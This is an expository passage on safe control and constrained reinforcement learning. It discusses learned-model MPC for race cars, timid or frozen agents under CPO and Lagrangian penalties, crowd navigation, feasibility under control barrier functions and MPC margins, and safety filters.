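Racing makes the trade-off easy to see, because the fastest line often runs close to the edge of the track. In *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars*, Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger (2017) simulated a car whose physical parameters differed from the controller's simple model by up to 15%. They used 350 data points from one lap to learn the difference, then set a safety margin based on the learned model's remaining uncertainty.

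They compared it with a controller that used only the simple model and one that was given the car's true parameters. The results below are averages over 200 laps with random disturbances. The violation score is the average squared distance beyond the permitted part of the track, multiplied by 1,000.

| Controller | Lap time (s) | Violation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 9.55 | 65.11 | 1.20 |
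| Learned model, full version | 8.80 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Learned model, fast version | 8.90 | 1.20 | 0.28 |
| True parameters | 8.76 | 2.88 | 0.33 |

The fast version was 7% quicker than the simple model and reduced the violation score by 98%. The comparison makes the simple model look better than it was, because it excludes eight laps in which that model's car lost the track completely.

The controller with the true parameters was 0.04 seconds faster than the full learned version, but its violation score was four times as high. Even without disturbances, it cut corners because it approximated continuous motion inaccurately when dividing it into time steps. The learned model corrected part of this error. The faster car gained some of its time outside the permitted area, so the 0.04-second difference does not accurately measure how much the safety margin slows the car.

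Computing time also affected both speed and safety. The full learned version took about 102 milliseconds to plan each action, but the car needed a new action every 30 milliseconds. The fast version summarised the data with 10 points near the planned path. It took about 12 milliseconds, plus 2.5 to prepare the summary. The approximation added 0.1 seconds to the average lap and raised the violation score.

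### Race cars on a real track

Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger repeated the comparison with real remote-controlled cars. Each controller drove 20 laps:

| Controller | Average lap (s) | Best lap (s) | Prediction error | Plans ready within 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 10.32 | 9.65 | 0.73 | 76.3% |
| Learned model with margin | 9.61 | 9.27 | 0.33 | 99.8% |

The average lap improved by 0.71 seconds, or almost 7%, while the best lap improved by only 0.38 seconds, or 4%. The simple controller drove erratically and had several small collisions with the track edges. It often reached higher top speeds on the straights, then had trouble braking for the next slow corner. This risk sometimes produced a fast lap. The best time comes from one of those laps, while the average also includes laps where the risk failed.

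The learned controller was more consistent, with a gap of 0.34 seconds between its average and best laps, about half that of the simple controller. Hewing and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the better model and partly to the margin, which helped prevent collisions and other large mistakes. Caution can therefore increase average speed in this task, because a car that hits the edge loses more time than it saved by going faster.

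The learned controller had a better model and a safety margin, and it finished its calculations on time more often, so the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences. When the simple controller's predictions failed, it had to change its plan substantially, which slowed its calculations. Running the learned model without a margin would show how much the margin reduces or increases speed.

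The margin in both racing studies was also small. It was one standard deviation in the most uncertain direction, and it applied to only the first 20 of 30 planned steps on the real track and the first 15 in simulation. Its formula guarantees only a 39% probability that the car's position stays within the track, although the actual probability is usually higher because most errors don't push the car towards the nearest edge. A 99% guarantee would need a margin three times as wide. This could slow the car a lot on a narrow track, so the good results with one standard deviation may not carry over to stricter safety requirements.

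### Better models and narrower margins

In the racing experiments, the learned model both improved lap times and reduced violations. A controller with a poor model falls short of the best achievable trade-off between speed and safety, so it has room to improve on both. More accurate predictions help it choose better actions and reduce the uncertainty that the margin must cover.

Suppose the model's error has a variance of 0.03 at the next step and random noise has a variance of 0.01. The combined standard deviation is 0.2, and a 1% limit with normal errors needs a margin of 0.47. Removing the model's error completely would halve the standard deviation to 0.1, and the same 1% limit would need a margin of 0.23.

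More data cannot reduce the margin below 0.23 in this example, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the noise. To shrink it further, the engineer would have to reduce the disturbances, correct them more quickly or accept more violations. Collecting the data can also be unsafe. The real race car's training data came from driving with the simple controller, which was the one that hit the track edges.

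A good starting model reduces the data needed. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym*, a set of simulated tasks for comparing controllers with reinforcement learning agents. The tasks include balancing a pole on a moving cart and flying a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) along a set path. Their predictive controller combines an approximate physical model with a Gaussian process and tightens its constraints according to the remaining uncertainty.

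Before any training, this controller tracked its targets about as accurately as the reinforcement learning agents did after roughly 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. It reached its best performance with at most a tenth of their data. Yuan and colleagues attribute this largely to its physical model, which the agents lacked. On the cart task, the controller closely matched a standard controller with the correct physical parameters, even though its starting model was badly wrong.

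The predictive controller also needed much less data to reduce violations on the cart task. Yuan and colleagues compared it with PPO and with a version of PPO that has a "safety layer", which adjusts actions that a learned model predicts would break a constraint. After training, the predictive controller and PPO with the safety layer spent a similarly small share of time in violation. Ordinary PPO also improved but still spent more time in violation than either. The predictive controller's main advantage over PPO with the safety layer was therefore fewer violations early in training, which matters most when a real machine has to learn while operating.

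Yuan and colleagues also gave the quadrotor a path it could not follow exactly without breaking the constraints. The learning-based predictive controller stayed within the constraints and followed the path as closely as they allowed. A linear predictive controller with inaccurate parameters had more violations, and PPO with the safety layer had trouble balancing accurate flight with staying within the constraints.

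## When caution makes an agent timid

A cautious agent accepts a lower return in exchange for a lower cost, which moves it along the return–cost frontier. An agent is timid when it passes up safe, useful options and so falls below the frontier, earning less than it could at the same cost.

The delivery robot from earlier sections can stay parked (cost 0, return 0), take a slow route (cost 10, return 60) or take a fast one (cost 40, return 100). If the cost limit is 25 and the robot always takes the slow route, its return is 60 instead of the 80 possible within the limit. The robot is being cautious, because no policy with a cost of 10 or less has a higher return. It would be timid if it kept stopping for shadows on the slow route, so that its return fell to 30 while its cost stayed at 10.

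An agent is timid if another policy, or a mixture of policies, could earn a higher return at the same or a lower cost. For example, suppose a robot has a cost of 5 and a return of 20. Parking in half of all episodes and taking the slow route in the rest would earn 30 at the same cost, so the robot is timid, even though it earns more than a parked robot and is safer than one that always takes the slow route.

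A parked robot can pass this test. In the example, no other policy has zero cost, so parking is extreme caution. Parking would be timid if the robot could make some deliveries through an empty aisle at zero cost.

Finding a better policy proves that an agent is below the frontier. The true frontier is usually unknown, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that the agent is on it. An agent can also be below the frontier because of poor training rather than caution. Caution is not the cause if the same algorithm does just as badly without the constraint.

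### Learning to stand still

An untrained robot moves more or less at random, so it hits things often and rarely reaches its target. Suppose the delivery robot's first attempts have an average return of 1 and an average cost of 200, and the penalty weight λ is 1. Training can then go wrong as follows:

1. The robot's score, its return minus λ times its cost, is −199.
2. Moving less lowers the cost far more than it lowers the return, so each update makes the robot move less. Standing still scores 0.
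3. Once the robot stands still, it never reaches a target and collects no data showing that deliveries earn reward.
4. The slow route would score 60 − 10 = 50, but the robot tries only small variations on its current behaviour, and most small movements score worse than none.

A cost limit of zero makes timidity harder to escape. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026) point out in *SB-TRPO* that a Lagrangian method's multiplier, λ, can then never fall, because the measured cost is never below the limit. An untrained robot's collisions push λ up, and it stays up after the collisions stop. With a limit of 25, λ falls while the robot stands still, so moving can become worthwhile again.

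The evidence for this mechanism is mostly indirect. CAP barely moved at its highest penalty weight, and the four-legged robot that Achiam and colleagues trained with a heavy fixed penalty never learned to earn reward. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) warn in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* that large collision penalties can encourage freezing. They trained a simulated robot to cross a crowd and added a reward term that discourages getting too close to people, so the robot gets feedback before it hits anyone. But a collision penalty does not always teach a robot to stand still, since a version without this term still reached its goal without a collision in about 95% of episodes at crowd sizes it had trained on.

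### Updates that reduce only cost

When no nearby policy meets the cost limit, CPO makes a recovery update, which only reduces cost. Kanwar and colleagues argue that this makes CPO timid when the limit is zero:

1. The untrained policy violates the constraint, and so does every policy close to it, so CPO starts in recovery.
2. Because recovery updates ignore return, they often lead to a policy that is safe but useless.
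3. Once the cost reaches zero, CPO tries to raise the return again, but only through policies that keep the cost at zero.
4. The way from a useless safe policy to a useful one usually passes through policies with some cost, so CPO stays where it is.

This may also explain CPO's poor return with AutoCost's dense cost, which charged the robot for almost any useful movement.

SB-TRPO has no separate recovery phase. Each update must achieve a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available nearby, and uses any remaining room to raise the return. With β = 1, it is the same as CPO. In practice, SB-TRPO calculates the best steps for reducing cost and for raising return, then mixes them. Suppose the cost step would lower the cost by 4 and the return step would raise the cost by 2. With β = 0.75, the update must lower the cost by 3, so it combines five-sixths of the cost step with one-sixth of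 the return step: 5/6 × 4 − 1/6 × 2 = 3.

Kanwar and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with 11 other algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds, a cost limit of zero and β = 0.75. Four of the tasks show how much the comparison with CPO varied:

| Task | CPO return | CPO cost | SB-TRPO return | SB-TRPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.96 | 0.98 | 7.5 | 0.28 |
| Point Goal | −1.5 | 9.3 | 2.4 | 18 |
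| Point Button | −3.2 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 15 |
| Hopper Velocity | 880 | 0 | 860 | 0.0003 |

The clearest case of timidity is Car Circle, where a car earns reward for driving fast around a circle without crossing a boundary. SB-TRPO earned almost eight times as much reward as CPO, though both agents completed about 99% of episodes without a violation.

In Point Goal, SB-TRPO had a higher return but also a higher cost, so the table alone does not show that CPO was timid. Comparing CPO with a mixture of parking and SB-TRPO's policy settles the question. The reward is progress towards the target, so a parked robot earns 0, and its cost should be close to 0 because hazards and vases do not move by themselves. Parking in half of all episodes and using SB-TRPO's policy in the rest would earn about 1.2 at a cost of about 9, which beats CPO on both return and cost. Parking in every episode would also beat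 CPO on both. This calculation does not work for Point Button, where moving obstacles can hit a parked robot.

CPO did as well as SB-TRPO in Hopper Velocity, where a one-legged robot hops under a speed limit, so recovery updates do not always cause timidity.

Kanwar and colleagues also measured the angle between each update and the direction that would raise the return fastest. A small update raises the return if the angle is below 90° and lowers it if above. CPO's updates were mostly around 90° or above, which suggests that it spent much of its training in recovery. On Car Circle, SB-TRPO's were mostly between 60° and 70°.

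SB-TRPO also differs from CPO in that it estimates return and cost without a critic. Adding a critic to SB-TRPO in Point Button raised its return from 1.9 to 5.0 and its cost from 15 to 36. But removing CPO's critic had no clear effect, so the critic probably does not explain CPO's low returns.

The parameter β seems to control caution. When Kanwar and colleagues raised it from 0.6 to 0.9 on two tasks, the share of episodes without a violation rose and the return fell, and the results lay close to a straight line. Most of the other algorithms were below that line or had negative returns.

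### Too little data about danger

An agent that keeps away from danger collects little data about where danger begins. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, describe a "safety paradox", in which an agent's estimates of what is safe get worse as the agent gets safer. Their agent estimates

danger of a state = average of γ^N,

where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.97, a violation 10 steps away gives 0.74, one 100 steps away gives 0.05, and no violation ever gives 0. The agent treats an action as safe if its estimated danger is at most 0.1.

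Yang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the relative error of this estimate. The bound rises with the average and the variance of N. They also prove that the variance of N is at least as large for a safer policy, meaning one less likely to move towards a violation at each step, so the bound rises as violations get rarer. But the proof covers only states from which the policy will eventually violate the constraint, and it assumes that each step is at least as likely as not to bring the violation closer.

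A random walk shows how the error grows. Suppose an agent starts ten steps from a hazard and moves towards it with probability p at each step, and otherwise moves away. With 100 simulated runs and γ = 0.97, the results are:

| p | Average steps to violation | Standard deviation | Ceiling on relative error | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 2.7 | 2% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 35 | 520% | 6% |

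The safer agent's estimate is about eight times less accurate, so the paradox is real in this example, but the ceiling greatly exaggerates it. (Yang and colleagues use a similar example. They overstate the variance by a factor equal to the starting distance, but it still rises as the agent gets safer.)

An agent that overestimates the danger of a state stays away and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. If it had underestimated the danger, it would have gone there, violated the constraint and corrected the estimate. Overestimates of danger should therefore last longer than underestimates, unless the agent has a reason to explore, such as the raised reward estimates in OptPess-LP.

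Feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI) collects the missing data by training a second policy to violate the constraint while staying close to the main one. When more than 95% of recent samples look safe, the second policy collects half of the new data. The algorithm then reweights the samples to correct for the change in their source. The method is suitable only for simulators, because the second policy deliberately drives through hazards.

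Yang and colleagues tested FDPI on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds, and it had the lowest average cost of the nine algorithms in their main comparison. Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all tasks. Adding the second policy raised that share about tenfold in most of them and made the danger estimates more accurate in the four tasks where they measured the error. In the point robot's Goal task, the second policy reduced the average cost from 0.61 to 0.09, while the return fell from 26.5 to 25.8.

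In these experiments, a shortage of unsafe data led to sudden rises in cost. There is little sign that it made the agents timid, since average returns were almost the same with and without the second policy.

A separate test does contain a likely case of timidity. Yang and colleagues varied the danger threshold, which works as a safety margin because a lower threshold rules out more actions. For a simulated humanoid with a speed limit, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 cut the return from 81% to 49% of unconstrained PPO's without reducing the cost, which was already close to zero. The average over eight tasks looks more like ordinary caution, since lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 reduced the return from 96% to 88% of PPO's and the cost from 1% of PPO's to almost nothing.

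### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also be timid because of how it predicts other people's movements. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, describe the "freezing robot problem": in a complex enough crowd, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, notes that a workable path typically exists. The usual explanation has four steps:

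1. The robot predicts each person's path separately.
2. The further ahead it looks, the larger the area each person might occupy. If someone could drift sideways at up to 0.5 metres per second in either direction, that area is 4 metres wide after 4 seconds.
3. The planner rules out any path that crosses one of these areas.
4. Two people walking 4 metres apart can then block an 8-metre hall, even if both would have walked straight ahead.

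*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion". Trautman shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows every person's path exactly, so more accurate predictions are not enough to prevent freezing. If people are walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. They might make room, but a planner that treats them as moving obstacles does not allow for that.

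Trautman therefore built a planner that predicts how the robot and the people around it will adjust to one another. He tested it against other planners in a Caltech dining hall, over 488 runs. His planner performed about as well as human operators at densities of almost 1 person per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his did. Making way for everyone can itself be dangerous, and one robot hit a wall while trying to do so.

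Robots may become too cautious well before they freeze. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one study in which performance fell by a factor of three as crowd density rose from 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not freeze until density reached 0.55.

More recent experiments cast doubt on cooperation as a general solution. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), 80 people built block towers in a space 3.5 metres square while a robot drove between workstations. The robot used five methods in turn to predict their movements. When it assumed people would stay where they were, it took less direct paths and reached fewer goals. More accurate predictions did not make the people and robot more productive overall.

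People also cooperated less than the robot did. At the Michigan site, their movements on average made collisions slightly more likely. The robot was more productive when its planner assumed people would cooperate than when it assumed they would stand still, but it was more productive still when the planner ignored people. Ignoring people is a questionable way to make a robot less timid, since participants felt less comfortable with a robot that ignored them than with one that used a learned prediction model.

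Zhang and colleagues compared their learned policy with ORCA among 11 to 21 simulated pedestrians in an arena 3 metres square. ORCA is a standard method that picks a collision-free velocity, assuming that everyone shares the work of avoiding collisions. As the crowd grew, ORCA's rate of reaching the goal without a collision fell from 95.2% to 74.8% of episodes, and it froze more often. The learned policy's rate fell from 96.2% to 86.4%, and it was frozen less than 1% of the time.

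ORCA froze in dense crowds because often no velocity satisfied all its constraints. It had everyone's exact position and velocity, so worst-case forecasts did not cause the freezing. The learned policy's higher success rate does not prove that ORCA was timid. The learned policy reached the goal in over 99% of episodes, but in about 13% of episodes it got there after at least one collision. If ORCA collided less often, the two methods may have balanced safety and progress differently.

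### Finding the cause

Watching a robot in an empty room helps show whether it froze because of its predictions or learned to stand still in training. If its predictions were the cause, it will start moving when the people leave, without any retraining; otherwise it will probably stay where it is.

A designer can check whether early penalties caused the problem by restarting training from a competent policy with the same penalty weight. If the agent keeps working, its early training had trapped it. If it stops again, standing still is probably the best policy under that penalty, and the weight is too high. For CPO, the training log shows how many updates were recovery updates and whether the return fell during them. The designer can test for a lack of data by adding unsafe examples from a simulator. If the agent then enters areas it used to avoid, and its return rises without a rise in cost,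 false alarms were making it too cautious.

Narrowing the margin does little to help a robot that learns to stand still early in training. If its first attempts have a cost of 200, they are far over the limit whether the limit is 20 or 25. The exception is a margin that lowers the limit to zero, because removing that margin lets the multiplier fall again.

CPO can benefit more from a smaller margin. Kanwar and colleagues estimate that learning requires a cost of around 17 in the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 in Point Push and well below 1 in the circle and speed tasks. If the true limit is 25 and the designer has been aiming for 5, raising the target to 20 might be enough to get CPO out of recovery. If the true limit is zero, there is no margin to remove, so the algorithm has to change.

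When an agent has too little data, a narrower margin lets it approach the boundary and learn where it is, but it will learn partly through violations. The humanoid's return recovered at the looser threshold without a rise in cost, though that result does not show whether better data caused the recovery.

Trautman found that keeping the predicted uncertainty about each person small prevents a robot from freezing in a sparse crowd. When people walk shoulder to shoulder, there is no gap even with a margin of zero, so the robot can get through only if they make room for it.

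## When a margin leaves no permitted action

A safety margin can make an agent pass up good options that are still permitted, and a wide enough margin can leave no policy or action that meets the tightened constraint. The agent still has to do something, and what it does then depends on details of the algorithm that the designer may never have considered.

### Margins wider than the Slater gap

Suppose the delivery robot can no longer park because parking would block an aisle. It still has the slow route (cost 10, return 60) and the fast route (cost 40, return 100), and the cost limit is still 25. Its lowest possible cost is now 10, so the Slater gap is 15. Each unit of margin up to 15 still reduces the return by 1.33. A margin of 16 lowers the limit to 9, which no mixture of the two routes can meet.

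A designer can't tell from the lost return that a wider margin will leave no permitted action, because the optimal multiplier is 1.33 for every margin below 15.

When the margin exceeds 15, the cost always exceeds the limit, so the multiplier λ in a Lagrangian method keeps rising and never converges. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the usual update, in which λ changes by a step size times the difference between the measured cost and the limit. With a margin of 20, the limit is 5 and the robot's cost is never below 10, so the difference is always at least 5. If the step size is 0.01, λ rises by at least 0.05 per update and reaches 50 within 1,000 updates. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), which gives each state its own multiplier, proves that the multiplier goes to infinity in any state where no policy can meet the constraint.

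A very large multiplier makes return almost irrelevant. If λ reached 1,000 and the robot had a third route with a cost of 9.9 and a return of 1, the robot would take that route, giving up 59 of return to reduce cost by 0.1. The multiplier also stays high after the margin is removed. If the designer restores the limit of 25 when λ is 50 and the robot's cost is 10, λ falls by only 0.15 per update and needs over 300 updates to get back to 1.33. CPO fails in a different way, by continuing to make recovery updates, as it did with AutoCost's limit of −1.0.

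A cap on λ stops the growth. In FlexDOME, Zuo and colleagues set the cap at 4H/G, where H is the number of steps per episode and G is the Slater gap. With 5 steps and a gap of 2.5, the cap is 8. While λ stays at its cap, the algorithm applies a fixed penalty, and a cap that is too low can let the agent break even the true limit. With a cap of 1, for example, the robot would take the fast route at a cost of 40. A designer who overestimates the gap will set FlexDOME's cap too low.

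FlexDOME's margin may be wider than the gap in early episodes. Until the margin falls to half the gap, the proof uses the worst case for both return and violations, so each episode counts as a loss of H. A margin of half the gap leaves room below the tightened limit. Without that room, the optimal multiplier could be arbitrarily large. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a margin that starts at twice the gap takes 64 episodes to shrink to the size of the gap and 4,096 to shrink to half of it.

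A designer with a simulator can check beforehand whether a margin fits by training one agent to minimise cost and ignore return. If that agent reaches a cost of 10 and the limit is 25, any margin below 15 fits. An agent that has not finished training will have a higher cost than necessary, so the check will understate the largest margin that fits.

### Feasibility at a single moment

A CMDP's limit applies to average cost over episodes, but many controllers have to satisfy a constraint at every moment. Whether they have a permitted action then depends on the current state. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, worked out when one exists for controllers that use a control barrier function. This is a function B that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller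 may choose only actions for which

rate of change of B + γ(B) ≥ 0,

where γ is an increasing function that equals zero when B does. B may fall quickly while the system is far from the boundary, but only slowly near it, and not at all once it gets there.

Their test case is adaptive cruise control. A car tries to travel at 24 metres per second while staying at least 1.8 seconds behind a car doing 14, so B is the distance between them minus 1.8 times the rear car's speed. Take γ(B) = 0.5B as an illustration. At 20 metres per second and a distance of 40 metres, B is 4. The distance is shrinking by 6 metres per second, and each m/s² of braking adds 1.8 to the rate of change of B. The condition is therefore

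−6 + 1.8 × braking + 2 ≥ 0,

and the car must brake at 2.2 m/s² or more.

If the car's model is unreliable, the controller subtracts a safety margin from the left-hand side, equal to a multiple of the standard deviation that a Gaussian process gives for the model's error. The width of this margin depends on the action. For example, if the car's mass is uncertain, the effect of its brakes is too, so the result becomes less certain the harder the car brakes.

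Suppose the uncertainty term is 0.9 per m/s² of braking. Each m/s² then adds a guaranteed 0.9 to the left-hand side instead of 1.8, and the car has to brake at 4.4 m/s². If the term is 2 per m/s², braking harder makes the left-hand side smaller, so no amount of braking is permitted.

For a single control input u, and leaving out correlations between errors, the condition is

a + pu ≥ √(r² + q²u²).

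Here a is the predicted left-hand side with no control, p is how much each unit of control adds to it, r is the uncertainty with no control, and q is how fast uncertainty grows with control. If p is larger than q (ignoring signs), a strong enough input always satisfies the condition, because the control's power to restore safety grows faster than the uncertainty it adds. If p is smaller than q, a permitted action exists only when

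a ≥ r√(1 − p²/q²),

which means that the state must already be safe enough with little or no control. A car that knows too little about its brakes can therefore drive along without difficulty at 50 metres, where a is 1, and have no permitted action at 40 metres, where a is −4.

Castañeda and colleagues prove a version for any number of inputs. Their version puts no limit on how strong the control can be, but real brakes have a limit. If the car above needs to brake at 4.4 m/s² and can manage only 4 m/s², it also has no permitted action.

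In the simulation, the basic model set the car's mass at 1,650 kg, half the true figure, and also halved its rolling resistance. A controller that relied on this model broke the distance rule after about 7 seconds. Castañeda and colleagues used the data from that run to train the Gaussian process, then ran the cautious controller until it had no permitted action or broke the rule. They added the new data and repeated the process. The controller always ran out of permitted actions before it became unsafe, which they attribute to the 95% confidence level behind the uncertainty term. After seven episodes and 189 data points, the controller completed the run safely and closely matched one that used the true model, so by then the margin reduced performance very little.

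Running out of permitted actions was a useful warning in the simulator, where the run could stop, but a real car would still have been closing in on the car ahead.

### Collecting data so that feasibility lasts

A car on a clear road mostly speeds up, so its controller collects a lot of data on accelerating and little on braking. When the car needs to brake, too little braking data may leave the controller with no permitted action. *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by having the controller monitor how far the brakes' predicted effect exceeds the uncertainty that braking adds. When the difference gets too small, the car brakes briefly and records how it responds. It also takes regular measurements of whatever it is doing.

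In one test, a car started with no data, 100 metres behind another car. Using only the regular measurements, it ran out of permitted actions as it approached the car ahead, and then became unsafe. It stayed safe throughout when it also took extra measurements from braking. It never needed these extra measurements if it started with good data about braking.

To ensure that it always has a permitted action, the car occasionally brakes when nothing is in its way. The guarantee also depends on having a safe control direction at the start, from either a good model or a few measurements near the starting state.

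### Recursive feasibility

A predictive controller has a similar problem because it plans only a short way ahead. Its plan can satisfy every constraint and still lead to a state with no permitted action. Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues (2015), in *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, define recursive feasibility, which prevents this, as a guarantee that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step, whatever disturbance occurs.

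The usual proof reuses the old plan. The controller drops the step it has just taken, keeps the rest, and adds a step at the end. To ensure that a permitted extra step exists, the designer requires every plan to end in a region where some known action keeps the system inside.

This works only if the rest of the old plan is still permitted after a disturbance, which a chance constraint does not ensure. Suppose a robot must stay within 1 metre of a corridor's centre line with 95% probability on each side. Its error at each step is close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and never exceeds 0.3 metres. Two steps ahead, the margin is 0.23 metres, so the plan may take the robot up to 0.77 metres from the centre line. If the first error then pushes the robot 0.3 metres towards the wall, the same plan leads to 1.07 metres. That position is now only one step ahead, where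 the limit is 0.84 metres. The robot may be able to steer back in time, but this is not guaranteed.

A common remedy is to assume the worst possible error at every step but one, and to apply the 95% requirement only to the remaining one. Lorenzen and colleagues note that this is rather restrictive. For the corridor, the margins in metres would be:

| Steps ahead | 95% margin only | Worst-case margin, no corrections | Worst-case margin, each correction halves the deviation |
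|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.06 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 2.86 | 0.46 |

By the fourth step, the worst-case margin without corrections exceeds the corridor's half-width. No position is permitted at that step, so a controller that plans four steps ahead has no solution even when the robot is on the centre line. With corrections, the margin levels off below half a metre.

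Lorenzen and colleagues use a less restrictive rule, which constrains only the first step. Whatever the disturbance, the next state must be one from which the controller can still find a plan. They also add an adjustable amount of tightening, which caps the probability that the old plan stops working. Setting the cap at zero brings back the worst-case margins. A higher cap lets the controller operate from more states but weakens the guarantee on its average performance. The method applies to linear systems with bounded disturbances, and the designer must compute the set of acceptable next states in advance.

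Another way to protect the old plan is to apply the tightened constraint to an imaginary trajectory that disturbances cannot affect. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) and Liu, Ma and Chen's *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) both prove recursive feasibility this way. But the margin must then cover how far the real system may have drifted from the imaginary one since the start. Liu, Ma and Chen's margin levels off if deviations shrink, but it grows by a factor of 117 over 50 steps if the system can amplify deviations by 10% per step.

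Liu, Ma and Chen warn that an overly conservative margin can leave no permitted action, and they use a tighter formula to avoid this. Raising the required probability of safety from 99.9% to 99.99% widens their margin by at most about 15%, whereas a Chebyshev margin would more than triple. In their simulation of a wheeled robot driving between obstacles, the tighter formula left it a path through gaps of reasonable width. An earlier formula could require exponentially wider gaps.

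Learning adds further ways to lose feasibility. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) shows that when a neural network replaces the planner to save computing time, recursive feasibility holds as long as the network's error stays below a set bound. Updating the model during operation can also invalidate the old plan, so the controller in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) keeps a collection of models and can interpolate freely between them. *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) estimates the worst-case error from data, so even its worst-case guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

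Some designers accept a small risk of losing feasibility. *Output Feedback Stochastic MPC with Hard Input Constraints* (2023) presents a method that lets them set the maximum rate at which this happens. Even a low rate can add up over many steps. If the chance is 1% at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of losing feasibility at least once in 100 steps is 63%.

### Fallbacks and their side effects

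Engineers often soften the constraint with a slack variable s, which loosens it at a penalty:

planned position ≤ limit − margin + s,

with c × s² added to the quantity the controller minimises. The planner can then always find a solution, as long as the constraints without slack don't conflict. But a solution no longer implies safety. For the controller in *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the proof bounds the possible violation and shows that no slack is needed only with high probability.

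Adding slack to a constraint first uses up the margin, and any slack beyond that allows plans that exceed the true limit. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and the margin is 0.47 metres, which gives a 1% probability of a violation. A slack of 0.27 metres leaves a margin of one standard deviation and raises that probability to 16%. A slack of 0.47 metres removes the whole margin and raises it to 50%.

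A weak penalty causes violations even when the tightened problem has a solution. A squared penalty is close to zero for a tiny slack, so the controller uses some slack whenever the constraint binds. The amount is roughly the shadow price divided by 2c, where c is the penalty weight. With a shadow price of 4 and c = 10, the slack is 0.2. Capone and colleagues avoid this by adding slack only when the planner has no solution. They start with the nearest planned step and use a penalty weight of 10^16.

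Minimising slack can also lead to the wrong action. In the earlier example of a car 40 metres behind another, with an uncertainty term of 2 per m/s² of braking, the slack needed is 4 + 0.2 × braking, which is smallest when the car doesn't brake. The car would coast, and B would reach zero in less than a second, even though the brakes would probably have worked. Castañeda and colleagues allow slack only on the goal of reaching the desired speed, not on the safety condition.

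A backup controller that only brakes would avoid this mistake, but it has to take over early enough. If it brakes at 2 m/s² from 20 m/s, B falls by another 1.44 before it starts to rise. The backup therefore keeps the car safe if it takes over when B is 4, but not when B is 1, so waiting for the planner to fail may be too late. Hard braking can also cause harm that the constraint doesn't measure, such as a collision from behind.

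The designer can instead let the controller narrow the margin until a solution exists. The trouble is that planners tend to fail when the system is close to its limit or the model is very uncertain, which is when the margin matters most. Suppose a margin that allows 1% violations fits in 95% of time steps. In the other 5%, the controller drops the margin and plans right up to the limit, where the probability of a violation is 50%. The overall rate is

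0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45%.

With normally distributed errors, the original margin is 2.33 standard deviations. Narrowing it to 2.05 would allow a 2% violation rate. If the narrower margin left a permitted action at every step, it would cause fewer violations than the original.

Capone and colleagues' method of learning the margin accounts for this effect because it counts violations at every recorded step, including those that use the fallback. In their power converter experiments, the share of steps that satisfied the constraint still rose locally as the margin widened.

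## When safety need not cost return

A safety measure can lower an agent's return even when an equally safe policy with a higher return exists. Some researchers argue that much of the reported loss of return from safety measures is avoidable in this sense. Their strongest theoretical result concerns safety filters, which check each action an agent proposes and replace the unsafe ones. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an agent trained behind an ideal filter can eventually earn as much return as the best policy that is always safe.

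### A filter that blocks only what it must

The theorem covers problems in which the agent must never enter a failure state, such as a collision. The safe set contains only states from which some way of acting is certain to avoid failure. For example, a car that can only brake needs 4 metres to stop from 4 m/s if it decelerates at 2 m/s². If it is 3 metres from a wall at that speed, it is already outside the safe set, even though it has not crashed yet.

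A perfect filter meets two conditions in every safe state:

1. Whatever the agent proposes, the filter passes on an action that is certain to keep the system in the safe set.
2. If the agent's own action would do that, the filter leaves it alone.

With such a filter, the agent never fails, even early in training. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges here, provided it still explores enough. The policy it converges to, run through the same filter, achieves as high a return as the best policy that never fails.

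The proof compares the choices available in each state. The first condition ensures that the filter lets through only safe actions, and the second ensures that every safe action can get through. The agent behind the filter therefore has the same options as an agent that knows which actions are safe and picks only from those. Both agents also face the same rewards and transitions, so their best achievable return is the same.

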